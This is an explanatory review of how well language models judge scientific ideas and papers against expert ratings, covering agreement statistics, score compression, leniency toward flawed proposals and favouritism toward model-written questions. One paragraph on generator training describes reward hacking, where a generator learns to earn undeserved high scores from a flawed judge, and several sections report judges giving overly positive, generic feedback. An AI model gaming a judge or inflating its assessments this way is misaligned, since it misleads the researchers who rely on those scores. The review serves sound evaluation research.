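# How reliable language models are as judges of scientific work, and how the strength gap between judge and generator distorts ratings

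## How a language model is used to rate scientific work

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives, called its prompt. Research groups use such models to propose research questions, hypotheses and experiments and to draft whole papers. They often use another model, the judge, to grade the results. The model or system that produced the work is the generator. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which applied the practice to chatbots, gave it its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge".

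*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the context (instructions, a grading scale, reference material) and ŷ is the verdict. Such a judge can draw only on x, C and what it learned in training. It cannot look anything up or run code, although newer "agentic" judges can.

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures for translations and summaries, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment* that these metrics do poorly on open-ended tasks. A research question has no reference text, and the same five papers can support a dozen good follow-up questions with hardly a word in common. Ground truth is a result established independently of any rater, such as a measured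 outcome or a checked proof. It would settle much of the doubt about an idea's quality, but for many ideas it comes years later or never.

The remaining option is to ask specialists, but their ratings are evidence about quality rather than ground truth, because specialists disagree. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) collected reviewers' novelty scores for 6,410 submissions to a machine-learning conference and dropped almost half of the submissions because the scores for a single paper lay more than a point apart. Expert ratings are also expensive. Earlier collections typically ended up with around 50 human ideas, since one group of specialists has to invent them and another has to assess them. The largest effort so far, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses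 derived from their own papers, and 6,749 took part. A language model acting as judge can rate the same hypotheses much faster, for the price of the computation.

### One rating, step by step

RINoBench, Schopf and Färber's benchmark of 1,381 research ideas, illustrates the full rating process. A language model condenses each submission into a template with a problem statement, an objective and a solution approach, so that the judge receives every idea in the same form. The judge also receives the titles and abstracts of related works cited in the submission, about 25 on average.

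The rubric defines a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that every aspect of the idea already exists in prior work, a 3 means that the idea combines known approaches in new ways or applies them in a new setting, and a 5 means that it is absent from existing work and might open a new direction. The prompt combines these parts and adds instructions to summarise the idea's contributions, compare them with the related works, and decide whether anything significant is new. The judge then writes two to four sentences of reasoning, followed by a whole-number score. The order matters because a language model produces text from left to right, so the reasoning becomes part of the input it uses to produce the score.

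Designers can add more to the judge's prompt. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists a reference answer, worked examples with known verdicts, and a rubric as the usual additions, though no reference answer exists for a novelty rating. Designers can also restrict what the judge considers. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) instruct the judge to ignore everything outside the supplied background papers, so a question that was answered ten years ago in a paper outside that set can still earn full marks.

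### Standalone and comparative scoring

In standalone scoring, also called pointwise, the judge rates each item alone on a fixed scale. In comparative scoring, the judge scores or ranks two or more items together in one prompt. This format is also called pairwise for two items and listwise for more.

Suppose the background paper describes a program trained to recognise crop disease from photographs of leaves, all taken under the same greenhouse lamps. A generator proposes the question "Does the program recognise the disease, or the colour of the lamp?" Sinhahajari and colleagues' rubric scores each question from 0 to 3 on originality, on addressing a gap in the background, and on non-obviousness. A judge that receives this question alone might give it 2, 3 and 2.

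The lamp question's rating may change when a second question is added to the same prompt, even though the lamp question's wording stays the same. If the second question is "Can chemical signals from the plant reveal the disease before any leaf changes colour?", the lamp question looks like a check that any careful reader would run, and its non-obviousness rating might drop to 1. If the second question is "Would more photographs help?", the rating might rise to 3.

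Standalone and comparative scoring can contradict each other. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, notes that an item scored 5 on its own may still lose a direct comparison with an item scored 4, and that pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared the best of five questions from GPT-5.5 with the question that human authors had pursued. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the two tied on non-obviousness in 48.4% of cases under standalone scoring and 12.4% under comparative scoring. When comparative scoring broke a tie, the generated question nearly always won.

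Standalone scoring takes one call per item. Comparing 100 ideas in all possible pairs takes 4,950 calls, and twice that if the evaluator also swaps the order within each pair, which is advisable. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Their remedy was to count a win only if the same answer won in both orders. They also argue that standalone scoring misses small differences and that its scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) adds that pairwise verdicts agree better with human ones but are more affected by length and tone, while standalone scoring is easier to fool with text written to trick the judge.

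### Four qualities that a rating can measure

Novelty is how far an idea departs from existing work. Soundness is whether the reasoning holds and the proposed method would answer the question. Feasibility is whether anyone could carry out the work with the money, data and instruments available. Importance is how much would follow if the work succeeded. A plan to photograph every leaf on Earth each morning is novel but not feasible. A larger repeat of a famous drug trial is sound, feasible and possibly important, but has little novelty.

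The criteria that apply also depend on what the judge is rating. A research question doesn't commit to a method, so there is little in it to judge as sound or unsound. Sinhahajari and colleagues chose questions over full ideas for this reason.

In practice the qualities trade off against each other. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses separately, from 1 to 9, on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Scientists rated a hypothesis as more feasible and probable, but less novel, the more it resembled their own work. Their willingness to pursue it rose more than twice as steeply with probability as with novelty. A single overall grade combines these qualities, so a claim that a judge "agrees with experts" means little unless we know which quality they agree on. In *InsightPro* (2026), which used six separate scales, human experts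 and model judges alike found soundness the hardest to agree on.

### Where the scores go

Language models are most visibly used as judges in papers that present a new idea-generating system and need to show that it beats earlier ones. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) cites a typical case in which GoAI, a system that arranges the literature as a graph, received a novelty score of 3.83, against 3.21 for an earlier system and 2.44 for plain prompting. These scores are Elo-based, so they come from wins and losses in pairwise contests, as chess ratings do.

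A research system can also use the scores internally, to choose which of its many generated hypotheses to develop. If a laboratory can run three experiments and has two hundred candidates, only the judge's top three matter, and a mistake there wastes months of work.

Ratings from a language model can also be used to train another model. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe CycleResearcher, in which one model writes papers and a second, CycleReviewer, simulates peer review. The reviewer's scores then guide further training of the first model. Errors in the judge do more damage here than in a ranking, because training pushes the generator towards whatever earns a high score, deserved or not. This failure is called reward hacking.

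### How to measure agreement

Researchers check a judge by comparing its ratings with those of experts. They use several statistics, and the same ratings can score well on one and poorly on another.

Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Suppose an expert gives five ideas the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 4, 3, 4 and 4. Then r is 0.58, close to the 0.56 between two human experts on 50 research proposals in *IdeaScientist* (2026). If the judge instead gives 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0, r is a perfect 1, even though the judge rated no idea as bad or excellent. Correlation ignores the level and spread of the scores. This matters because the six recent models in *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) mostly kept to the middle of the novelty scale.

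Rank correlations use only the order of the items. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If experts rank four systems A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs match and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. *Before the Action* (2026) reports a tau of 0.90 between its expert and model leaderboards, with 0.53 in biomedicine. Errors on single items cancel out when a leaderboard averages over many items, so a judge can rank systems well and still be poor at telling a good idea from a bad one.

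Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to inflate. Take 100 ideas, of which an expert calls 80 novel and a judge calls 90 novel. They agree on 74 novel ideas and on 4 that are not, which makes 78% agreement. But two raters who handed out "novel" at those rates blindfolded would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the ideas by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

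κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, the judge and the expert agree on 78% of the ideas, and they would agree on 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge rejected only 4 of the 20 ideas that the expert rejected.

### What "strength" means

A model's strength is its ability at a given task, and the strength gap is the difference in strength between generator and judge. Researchers usually have to estimate strength from a proxy. One proxy is parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model, but companies often keep this number secret. Another is the score on a general benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Accuracy on the task itself is the best of the three proxies, but measuring it requires ground truth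 or at least expert labels, and both are scarce in open-ended science.

These proxies can rank the same models in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, and a version of Vicuna-7B, which is about half the size and was tuned on about 3,000 good conversations. LLaMA-13B scored higher on MMLU (47.0 against 37.3) but lower for its chat answers (2.61 out of 10 against 5.95). The tuning had improved the smaller model's conversation without adding much to its factual knowledge.

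Model size is also an unreliable guide to how well a model judges. On Schopf and Färber's novelty task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.6 and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 9.5. Even GPT-5, the best model in the comparison, scored only 17.2. The measure is macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights all five novelty grades equally. A judge that answered "4" every time would score about 9, and the 70B model seems to have done nearly that. Its lower score is therefore weak evidence that the smaller model understands novelty better.

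A model that can solve a problem may still misgrade other models' answers to it. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on elementary mathematics problems that it could solve on its own, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and included its solution in the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3.

### The 2023 chat result and its limits

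Much of the confidence in model judges goes back to that same 2023 study. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answer was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the first part of each question were 66% for GPT-4 and 63% for humans. Correcting for the chance levels the study gives (50% without ties, 33% with them) puts GPT-4's agreement at about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

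This finding was solid for chat, but it does not transfer to scientific novelty. MT-Bench was designed to measure human preference, so a reader who prefers answer B is not making a mistake. Whether an idea is new, however, depends on literature that is mostly outside the prompt, and a reader can like an idea very much even if it is old.

The chat pairs were also often lopsided, because the six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters nearly 100% of the time for the most unequal pairs of models and about 70% of the time for the closest. Two proposals from good generators are more likely to be evenly matched. On actual hypotheses, none of the judges that Bao and colleagues prompted with the scientists' own rubric gave ratings that correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality.

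Authors still apply Zheng and colleagues' older agreement figure to scientific work. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that its judges matched two human annotators in 77% of comparisons on predicted impact and 72% on originality, and describes this as consistent with that figure. The impact result comes from 60 comparisons, with ties left out, and random guessing would have scored 50%.

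## How closely judge scores follow expert ratings

The survey of preprint authors by Bao and colleagues is also the largest test so far of model judges against specialists. A language model extracted from each preprint the puzzle behind the work, the factual background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded any background too close to those hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed new hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each scientist received five model-written hypotheses that differed clearly in meaning, and passed a comprehension test on the scales before rating them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, most of them in biology and medicine. All of these scientists knew that a model had written the hypotheses, so some ratings may reflect attitudes to AI as well as the ideas.

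Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers, then acted as judges. No correlation with the scientists' ratings was above 0.35, so even the best judge captured only about 12% of the variation in those ratings (the square of the correlation). o4-mini Deep Research came closest, and the easiest quality to match was the probability that a hypothesis is true. Giving each judge a persona built from the scientist's own ideas helped in most settings, though not significantly for o4-mini Deep Research.

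The judges also scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists used the whole scale and were harsh on weak ideas. When the researchers explicitly encouraged extreme scores, the standard deviation of the judges' ratings grew by only 0.33 points on the nine-point scale.

### What a narrow range of scores costs

Suppose an expert gives eight hypotheses the scores 2 through 9. A judge ranks them in the same order, but shrinks each score's distance from the average to a fifth and then rounds the score to a whole number.

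| Hypothesis | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Judge's score before rounding | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Judge's score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both sets of scores average 5.5, so comparing the averages would not reveal a problem. But a laboratory that can test only two hypotheses would find four tied at the top of the judge's scores. If it picks two of them at random, it gets the best two one time in six. Dropping everything below 4 would remove A and B on the expert's scores but nothing on the judge's. Small fluctuations also matter more on the judge's scale. A change in the prompt's wording that moves a score by one point can raise A level with H, which a one-point change could never do on the expert's scale.

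Ties also explain why some judges in the survey did worse than chance on novelty. Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which a scientist had rated one above the other and checked whether each judge's standalone scores put them in the same order. On novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 30% of the pairs, DeepSeek R1 for 41% and o4-mini Deep Research for 43%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ties count as misses, so these results don't necessarily mean that the judges preferred the worse idea. A judge that tied on 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest would score 30%. In the table above, 12 of the 28 possible pairs are ties, so a judge whose underlying order was perfect would still score only 57%.

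Compression is only part of the problem. The judge in the table still has a correlation of 0.87 with the expert, far above 0.35, so the real judges must also have put many hypotheses in the wrong order. Comparative scoring confirms this. When the researchers showed the judges both hypotheses and asked which was better, accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%, depending on the judge and the quality being judged, which is only slightly better than chance. The judges' choices also shifted when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

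### Novelty formulas and a trained reward model

Evaluators who distrust model judges sometimes calculate novelty from the text itself. Bao and colleagues tested several such measures on the same pairs:

- Word overlap counts how many two- or three-word sequences in the hypothesis are missing from the background.
- Semantic distance converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how far apart the lists are.
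- Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the hypothesis after reading the background.
- Entailment scores estimate whether the background already implies the hypothesis.

All of them performed near chance on novelty, as did GraphEval, a trained system that links similar ideas in a network and predicts an idea's quality from its neighbours. A likely reason is that unusual text doesn't always contain new ideas. Rewriting the question about greenhouse lamps in rarer words could raise its score on several of these measures without making it more novel. The measures also don't account for any literature beyond the supplied background.

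Training on expert preferences worked better. A reward model is a language model that outputs a score rather than text. The three leading general-purpose reward models, which learned from human preferences, scored between 47% and 55% on the survey's pairs. The researchers then trained their own from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They used the Bradley–Terry method, which assigns each hypothesis a score s and sets the probability that a scientist prefers A to B at

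P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences scientists expressed as likely as possible. An extra term pushes two scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

The biology version agreed with scientists whose ratings it had not trained on in 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social-science version reached 64%, 62% and 67%. Models trained only on novelty did worse than chance on feasibility, agreeing with scientists in 41% to 49% of pairs. This fits the trade-off between novelty and feasibility in the scientists' own ratings.

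For a human benchmark, the researchers used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that two independent reviewers preferred the same paper out of two 61.0% of the time. They conclude that their reward model exceeds the agreement between reviewers, but the two figures come from different tasks. The reviewers compared finished papers on overall merit, while the reward model predicted how one scientist rated short hypotheses on a single quality. With no special training, o4-mini Deep Research also reached 61% on novelty when it compared the hypotheses directly.

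### Good reasons and wrong grades

Hit rates don't show where a judge goes wrong. In RINoBench, Schopf and Färber scored the judges' written reasoning as well as their grades. GPT-4.1 split each justification into separate arguments and checked them against the human reviewers' arguments. GPT-5 recovered about 90% of the reviewers' points on what was already known and 86% of those on what was new. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5's arguments lacked support in the idea or the related works.

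The grades were much worse. None of the seven models gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers had graded 1, "not novel". The four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also didn't give a 5 to any of the 34 ideas that reviewers had graded 5. Most predictions were 3 or 4.

The best models were off by 0.93 grades on average, while a judge that answered "3" to every test idea would be off by 0.86. Schopf and Färber take some comfort from the average error of about one grade, but this comparison makes it less reassuring.

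A judge can reason well and still give the wrong grade. Suppose it correctly notes that an idea combines two known methods and adds one new step. That observation fits a grade of 2, 3 or 4, depending on how much the new step matters. The measured match in reasoning may also be somewhat inflated, because a language model merged the reviewers' comments into the reference justifications, and the benchmark includes only those whose arguments could be traced to the idea or the related works.

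Judges' reasoning also falls short of reviewers' when they see only part of a paper. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,684 papers from a language-processing conference with what reviewers had written about their novelty. The judge received only the sentences in which the authors describe their contribution, and wrote positive, neutral and negative comments. A reviewer's point counted as covered if at least one comment was close to it in meaning. GPT-4o covered 23% of the points and GPT-5 16%. SEA-E, a model tuned on peer reviews and also given retrieved text in this test, covered the most, at 27%.

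The gap between 90% and 23% is partly due to the different measures, but the inputs also differ. RINoBench supplies abstracts of related work, whereas GPT-4o had only the authors' own account of why their work is new. A reviewer may remember a similar paper from three years earlier that is missing from that account.

GPT-4o also differed from the human reviewers in tone, writing fewer negative comments and more neutral ones. In their survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise report that models working from a prompt alone tend to give feedback that is too positive and too generic, which is one reason developers started tuning them on real reviews. But SEA-S, another model tuned in this way, wrote far more negative comments than the human reviewers, and the NovBench researchers suspect that it invented some of the faults.

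### Flawed proposals

Leniency does the most damage when a judge decides which experiments go ahead. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave judges 1,099 research proposals and asked whether the planned experiments could properly test each proposal's hypothesis. They reconstructed the proposals from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, keeping the hypothesis and the experimental plan but removing the results. The labels came from the reviewers' separate scores for soundness, which were clearly high for 641 proposals and clearly low for 458. The researchers left out submissions with scores in between.

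A judge's true acceptance rate is the share of sound proposals it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of flawed ones it accepts. The researchers measured both under a standard prompt and under a strict one, which told the judge to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Judge | True acceptance, standard | False acceptance, standard | True acceptance, strict | False acceptance, strict |
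|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | 74.0% | 35.9% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean of 12 models | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |

The strict prompt made the judges harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Out of 50 sound and 50 flawed proposals, the average judge would accept 46 sound and 37 flawed ones under the standard prompt, and 18 sound and 10 flawed ones under the strict prompt. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed proposals, which measures how well a judge tells them apart, barely changed on average, from 17.8 percentage points to 16.3.

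However, the averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 separated sound from flawed proposals better under the strict prompt, with a difference of 38.6 points compared with 25.4 under the standard prompt. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the standard prompt, with a difference of 39.2 points, but under the strict one it rejected every proposal, sound or flawed. An evaluator can't know whether a prompt will make a particular model a better or worse judge without testing them together on labelled examples.

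Not seeing the papers' results doesn't explain the judges' leniency. The conference reviewers had read the full papers and may have marked down some proposals because of their results, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to label 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The mean false acceptance rate was 64.8% against these labels, almost the same as the 65.3% against the reviewers' labels for the same proposals.

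The judges can also detect obvious flaws in method. When the researchers took 100 sound proposals and gave them experiments that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But judges miss subtler faults, such as an unfair baseline or test data that have leaked into the training set. Access to the literature helped only a little. ScholarEval, a system that retrieves related papers before scoring an idea, still accepted 66% of the flawed proposals at the strictest threshold the researchers report.

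### Ratings of finished papers

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues had 12 models review 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences that all used a ten-point scale. Most models rated the papers higher than the human reviewers had, but by very different amounts. Llama-3.3-70B's scores were 1.5 to 2.4 points higher, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers at both ICLR conferences.

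The models especially overrated weak papers, so an evaluator couldn't correct their scores by subtracting a constant. Some models also used so little of the scale that no correction could recover a ranking. For ICLR 2025, Llama-3.3-70B gave 97% of the papers a score of 8 or more, while GPT-5.4-mini gave none of them a score that high. Human reviewers' verdicts on the same papers ranged from rejection to selection for a featured talk.

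The models' criticisms also differed in topic from those of the human reviewers. Unclear writing and organisation made up a much larger share of the humans' criticisms, by 14 to 20 percentage points compared with seven of the models. Many of the models more often criticised papers for leaving out details that another team would need to repeat the work. Most models matched the reviewers' topics more closely in their praise than in their criticism.

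### How far experts agree

Every figure so far measures judges against expert ratings, but experts often disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers rating each proposal. When two researchers working alone rated proposals that answered the same question, they preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

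The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not raise their agreement with colleagues outside the conversation, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. It was 83% when that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, but this figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs.

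The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know the relevant earlier work. More careful reading can remove misreadings but not differences in how researchers value novelty.

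Agreement is higher when the cases are clearer. The published scores in SoundnessBench imply that the 12 experts and the conference reviewers gave the same label to 260 of the 327 proposals (80%), for a Cohen's kappa of about 0.53. The reviewers accepted 80% of the proposals the experts labelled sound and 21% of those the experts labelled flawed. GPT-5.4 accepted 70% and 27%, much closer to the reviewers than to the average model, which accepted 91% and 65%. The comparison favours the reviewers because the benchmark includes only papers on which they largely agreed and leaves out those with middling scores.

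Scientists' ratings of the same idea can also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a set of ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each set contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that appeared both times without the researchers being told. The study measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone repeats their rating exactly and about 0 if the first rating doesn't help predict the second. It was 0.59 for overall quality. On a similar measure, originality reached 0.60 and clarity only 0.28. A single researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before we could be confident that their opinion had changed.

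The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance, and the evidence for the "drift" in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for inconsistency. The relative weight researchers gave to the different criteria did not change significantly.

Even an uncertain drift in ratings can mislead an evaluator about whether tuning a judge helped. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a model judge to the first round of ratings and used it to pick the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the unchanged human idea gained 0.44 points over the same period. Correcting for each researcher's own shift leaves a change of −0.16 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

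### The best score a judge could reach

If experts are inconsistent, no judge can agree with them perfectly. If each expert's rating is a shared opinion plus noise peculiar to that expert, and two experts correlate at r, a judge that reproduced the shared opinion exactly would correlate with either of them at √r. Two experts in *IdeaScientist* correlate at 0.56, so the limit there is 0.75. If the judge is instead trying to predict one scientist's own settled opinion, the consistency of 0.59 at Duke gives a limit of 0.77. Averaging several experts' ratings cancels out part of the noise and raises the limit, to about 0.89 for three experts who correlate at 0.56.

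These limits come from other studies that used different scales, so they apply only roughly to the large survey. But a correlation of 0.35 is less than half of 0.75, so noise in the scientists' ratings can explain some, but not most, of the judges' poor results.

A similar calculation works for pairs. Suppose a share p of experts prefers the first of two ideas, where p is at least one half. Two experts picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a judge that always sides with the majority matches a random expert with probability p. If two experts agree on a share A of all pairs, the best possible judge would match a single expert on at least A of the pairs and at most

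(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For a given level of agreement between experts, an ideal judge agrees with a single expert most often when every pair is equally contested, and least often when experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The conference reviewers agreed with each other on 61% of pairs, which puts an ideal judge's agreement with one of them between 61% and 73%. The biology reward model's 69% on novelty falls within that range. A judge can therefore exceed the agreement between two experts without understanding science better than they do, because it only has to avoid the noise in each person's ratings. Where experts agree on 53% of pairs, as the AI safety researchers did at first, even an ideal judge would agree with one of them on at most 62%.

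The large survey may also understate what current models can do, because its judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini) date from 2025 and much stronger models have since replaced them. Baig and colleagues tested models released up to the summer of 2026 on 92 pairs of proposals for which they had a confident expert preference. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was the best judge, at 60%, and all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way.

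Some of the remaining error arose because the judges, against the rubric's instructions, gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though the test covered only 18 pairs.

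## Why judges favour model-written and polished ideas

Several studies suggest that model judges systematically favour text that a language model has written or polished. Bao and colleagues, for example, report that their judges rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than human ones. This alone doesn't prove a bias, because the model-written hypotheses could be better. Researchers can test for bias by asking experts to rate the same items, or by changing the wording of an idea while keeping its content fixed.

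### How RQ-Bench works

Sinhahajari and colleagues built RQ-Bench to compare questions that models propose with questions that human researchers pursued. They started with about 200,000 computer-science papers, kept the most-cited tenth in each subfield, and dropped any not published in a journal or at a conference. Because papers rarely state their research question in one sentence, the team used language models to reconstruct it. The models identified the earlier works that had most influenced each paper and the gaps in those works that its authors set out to fill. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote a question linking the gaps to the paper's contribution. This produced 1,434 reference questions from 746 papers. Human checkers reviewed 50 of them and confirmed that each paper addressed its question.

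Six generators received the influential earlier works, but not the paper itself, and wrote five questions each. Two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also acted as judges and scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, gap addressing and non-obviousness. On non-obviousness, 0 means the next experiment any reader would propose and 3 means a striking angle that the background doesn't hint at. For each criterion, the outcome depends on

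d = (highest score among the five generated questions) − (score of the reference question)

The generator wins if d is positive, ties if d is zero and loses if d is negative. The table shows how often each generator won on non-obviousness.

| Generator | Gemini judge, standalone | Gemini judge, comparative | DeepSeek judge, standalone | DeepSeek judge, comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 39.5% | 32.7% | 31.2% |
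| gpt-oss-20b | 33.7% | 50.5% | 35.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.4% | 63.9% | 37.1% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40.0% | 69.9% | 35.9% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 69.7% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5% | 79.3% | 43.3% | 53.3% |

### The advantage of five attempts

The win rule gives the generator five chances and the reference one. Suppose all six questions are equally good, and a judge gives each of them a 1, 2 or 3 at random. A single generated question would win a third of the time, tie a third and lose a third. The best of five would win 62% of the time, tie 33% and lose only 5%. The best of five would also score 2.86 on average, compared with 2 for the reference.

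These numbers are close to some of the real results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged originality under standalone scoring, GPT-5.5 won 56% of the time, tied 34% and lost 10%. GPT-5.5's best question averaged 2.67 and the reference 1.90. The five questions from one generator are probably similar, which would shrink the advantage of taking the best one, but we can't tell by how much without the win rate of a single randomly chosen question.

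The rule also complicates the comparison between scoring formats. If all six questions are equally good and the judge never ties, the best of five wins five times out of six, or 83%. A format that only broke ties at random would therefore raise the generator's win rate. This may explain some of the jump from 44.5% to 79.3% for GPT-5.5. But with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, GPT-5.5's win rate fell slightly under comparative scoring, from 56.7% to 51.4% on originality and from 74.5% to 71.1% on gap addressing.

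The weakest generator's results are also evidence against a general preference for model-written questions. Under comparative scoring by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-30B won 39.5% of the time and lost 39.6% even with five attempts, so a single one of its questions can't have done better.

Other evidence that comparison enlarges a judge's preferences comes mostly from general writing tasks. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) is an early source for the finding above that length and tone affect pairwise verdicts more than standalone scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding a superficial feature such as assertiveness to one of two equally good answers reversed pairwise verdicts far more often than it reversed the order of standalone scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models picked winners between sets of answers whose average standalone scores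 differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. On many questions where the scores were almost equal, the verdict changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

When a judge must choose between two nearly equal texts, a small difference in tone may be its only basis for the choice.

### Fifty blinded comparisons

To check the judges, Sinhahajari and colleagues took 50 cases from language processing and machine learning. Two experts in these fields saw the reference question and one from GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which, and used the judges' rubric to decide which was less obvious.

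| Rater | GPT-5.5's question wins | Reference wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts preferred the reference, while the judges preferred the generated question. Expert 1's preference is far too lopsided to be chance. Expert 2's could be chance, because they chose the reference 28 times and GPT-5.5's question 19 times, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

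The best-of-five rule probably inflates the judges' win rates in this reversal. Their rates for the 50 cases (82% and 52%) are almost the same as for the whole benchmark (79% and 53%), where they scored all five questions and the highest score counted. The experts saw only one question. Under that rule, a judge with no preference could produce a figure near 82% if it rarely tied. The safer conclusion is that the judges missed the quality that made Expert 1, and perhaps Expert 2, prefer the references. Sinhahajari and colleagues don't specify whose scores selected the GPT-5.5 question that the experts saw, and an expert might have chosen a different one of the five.

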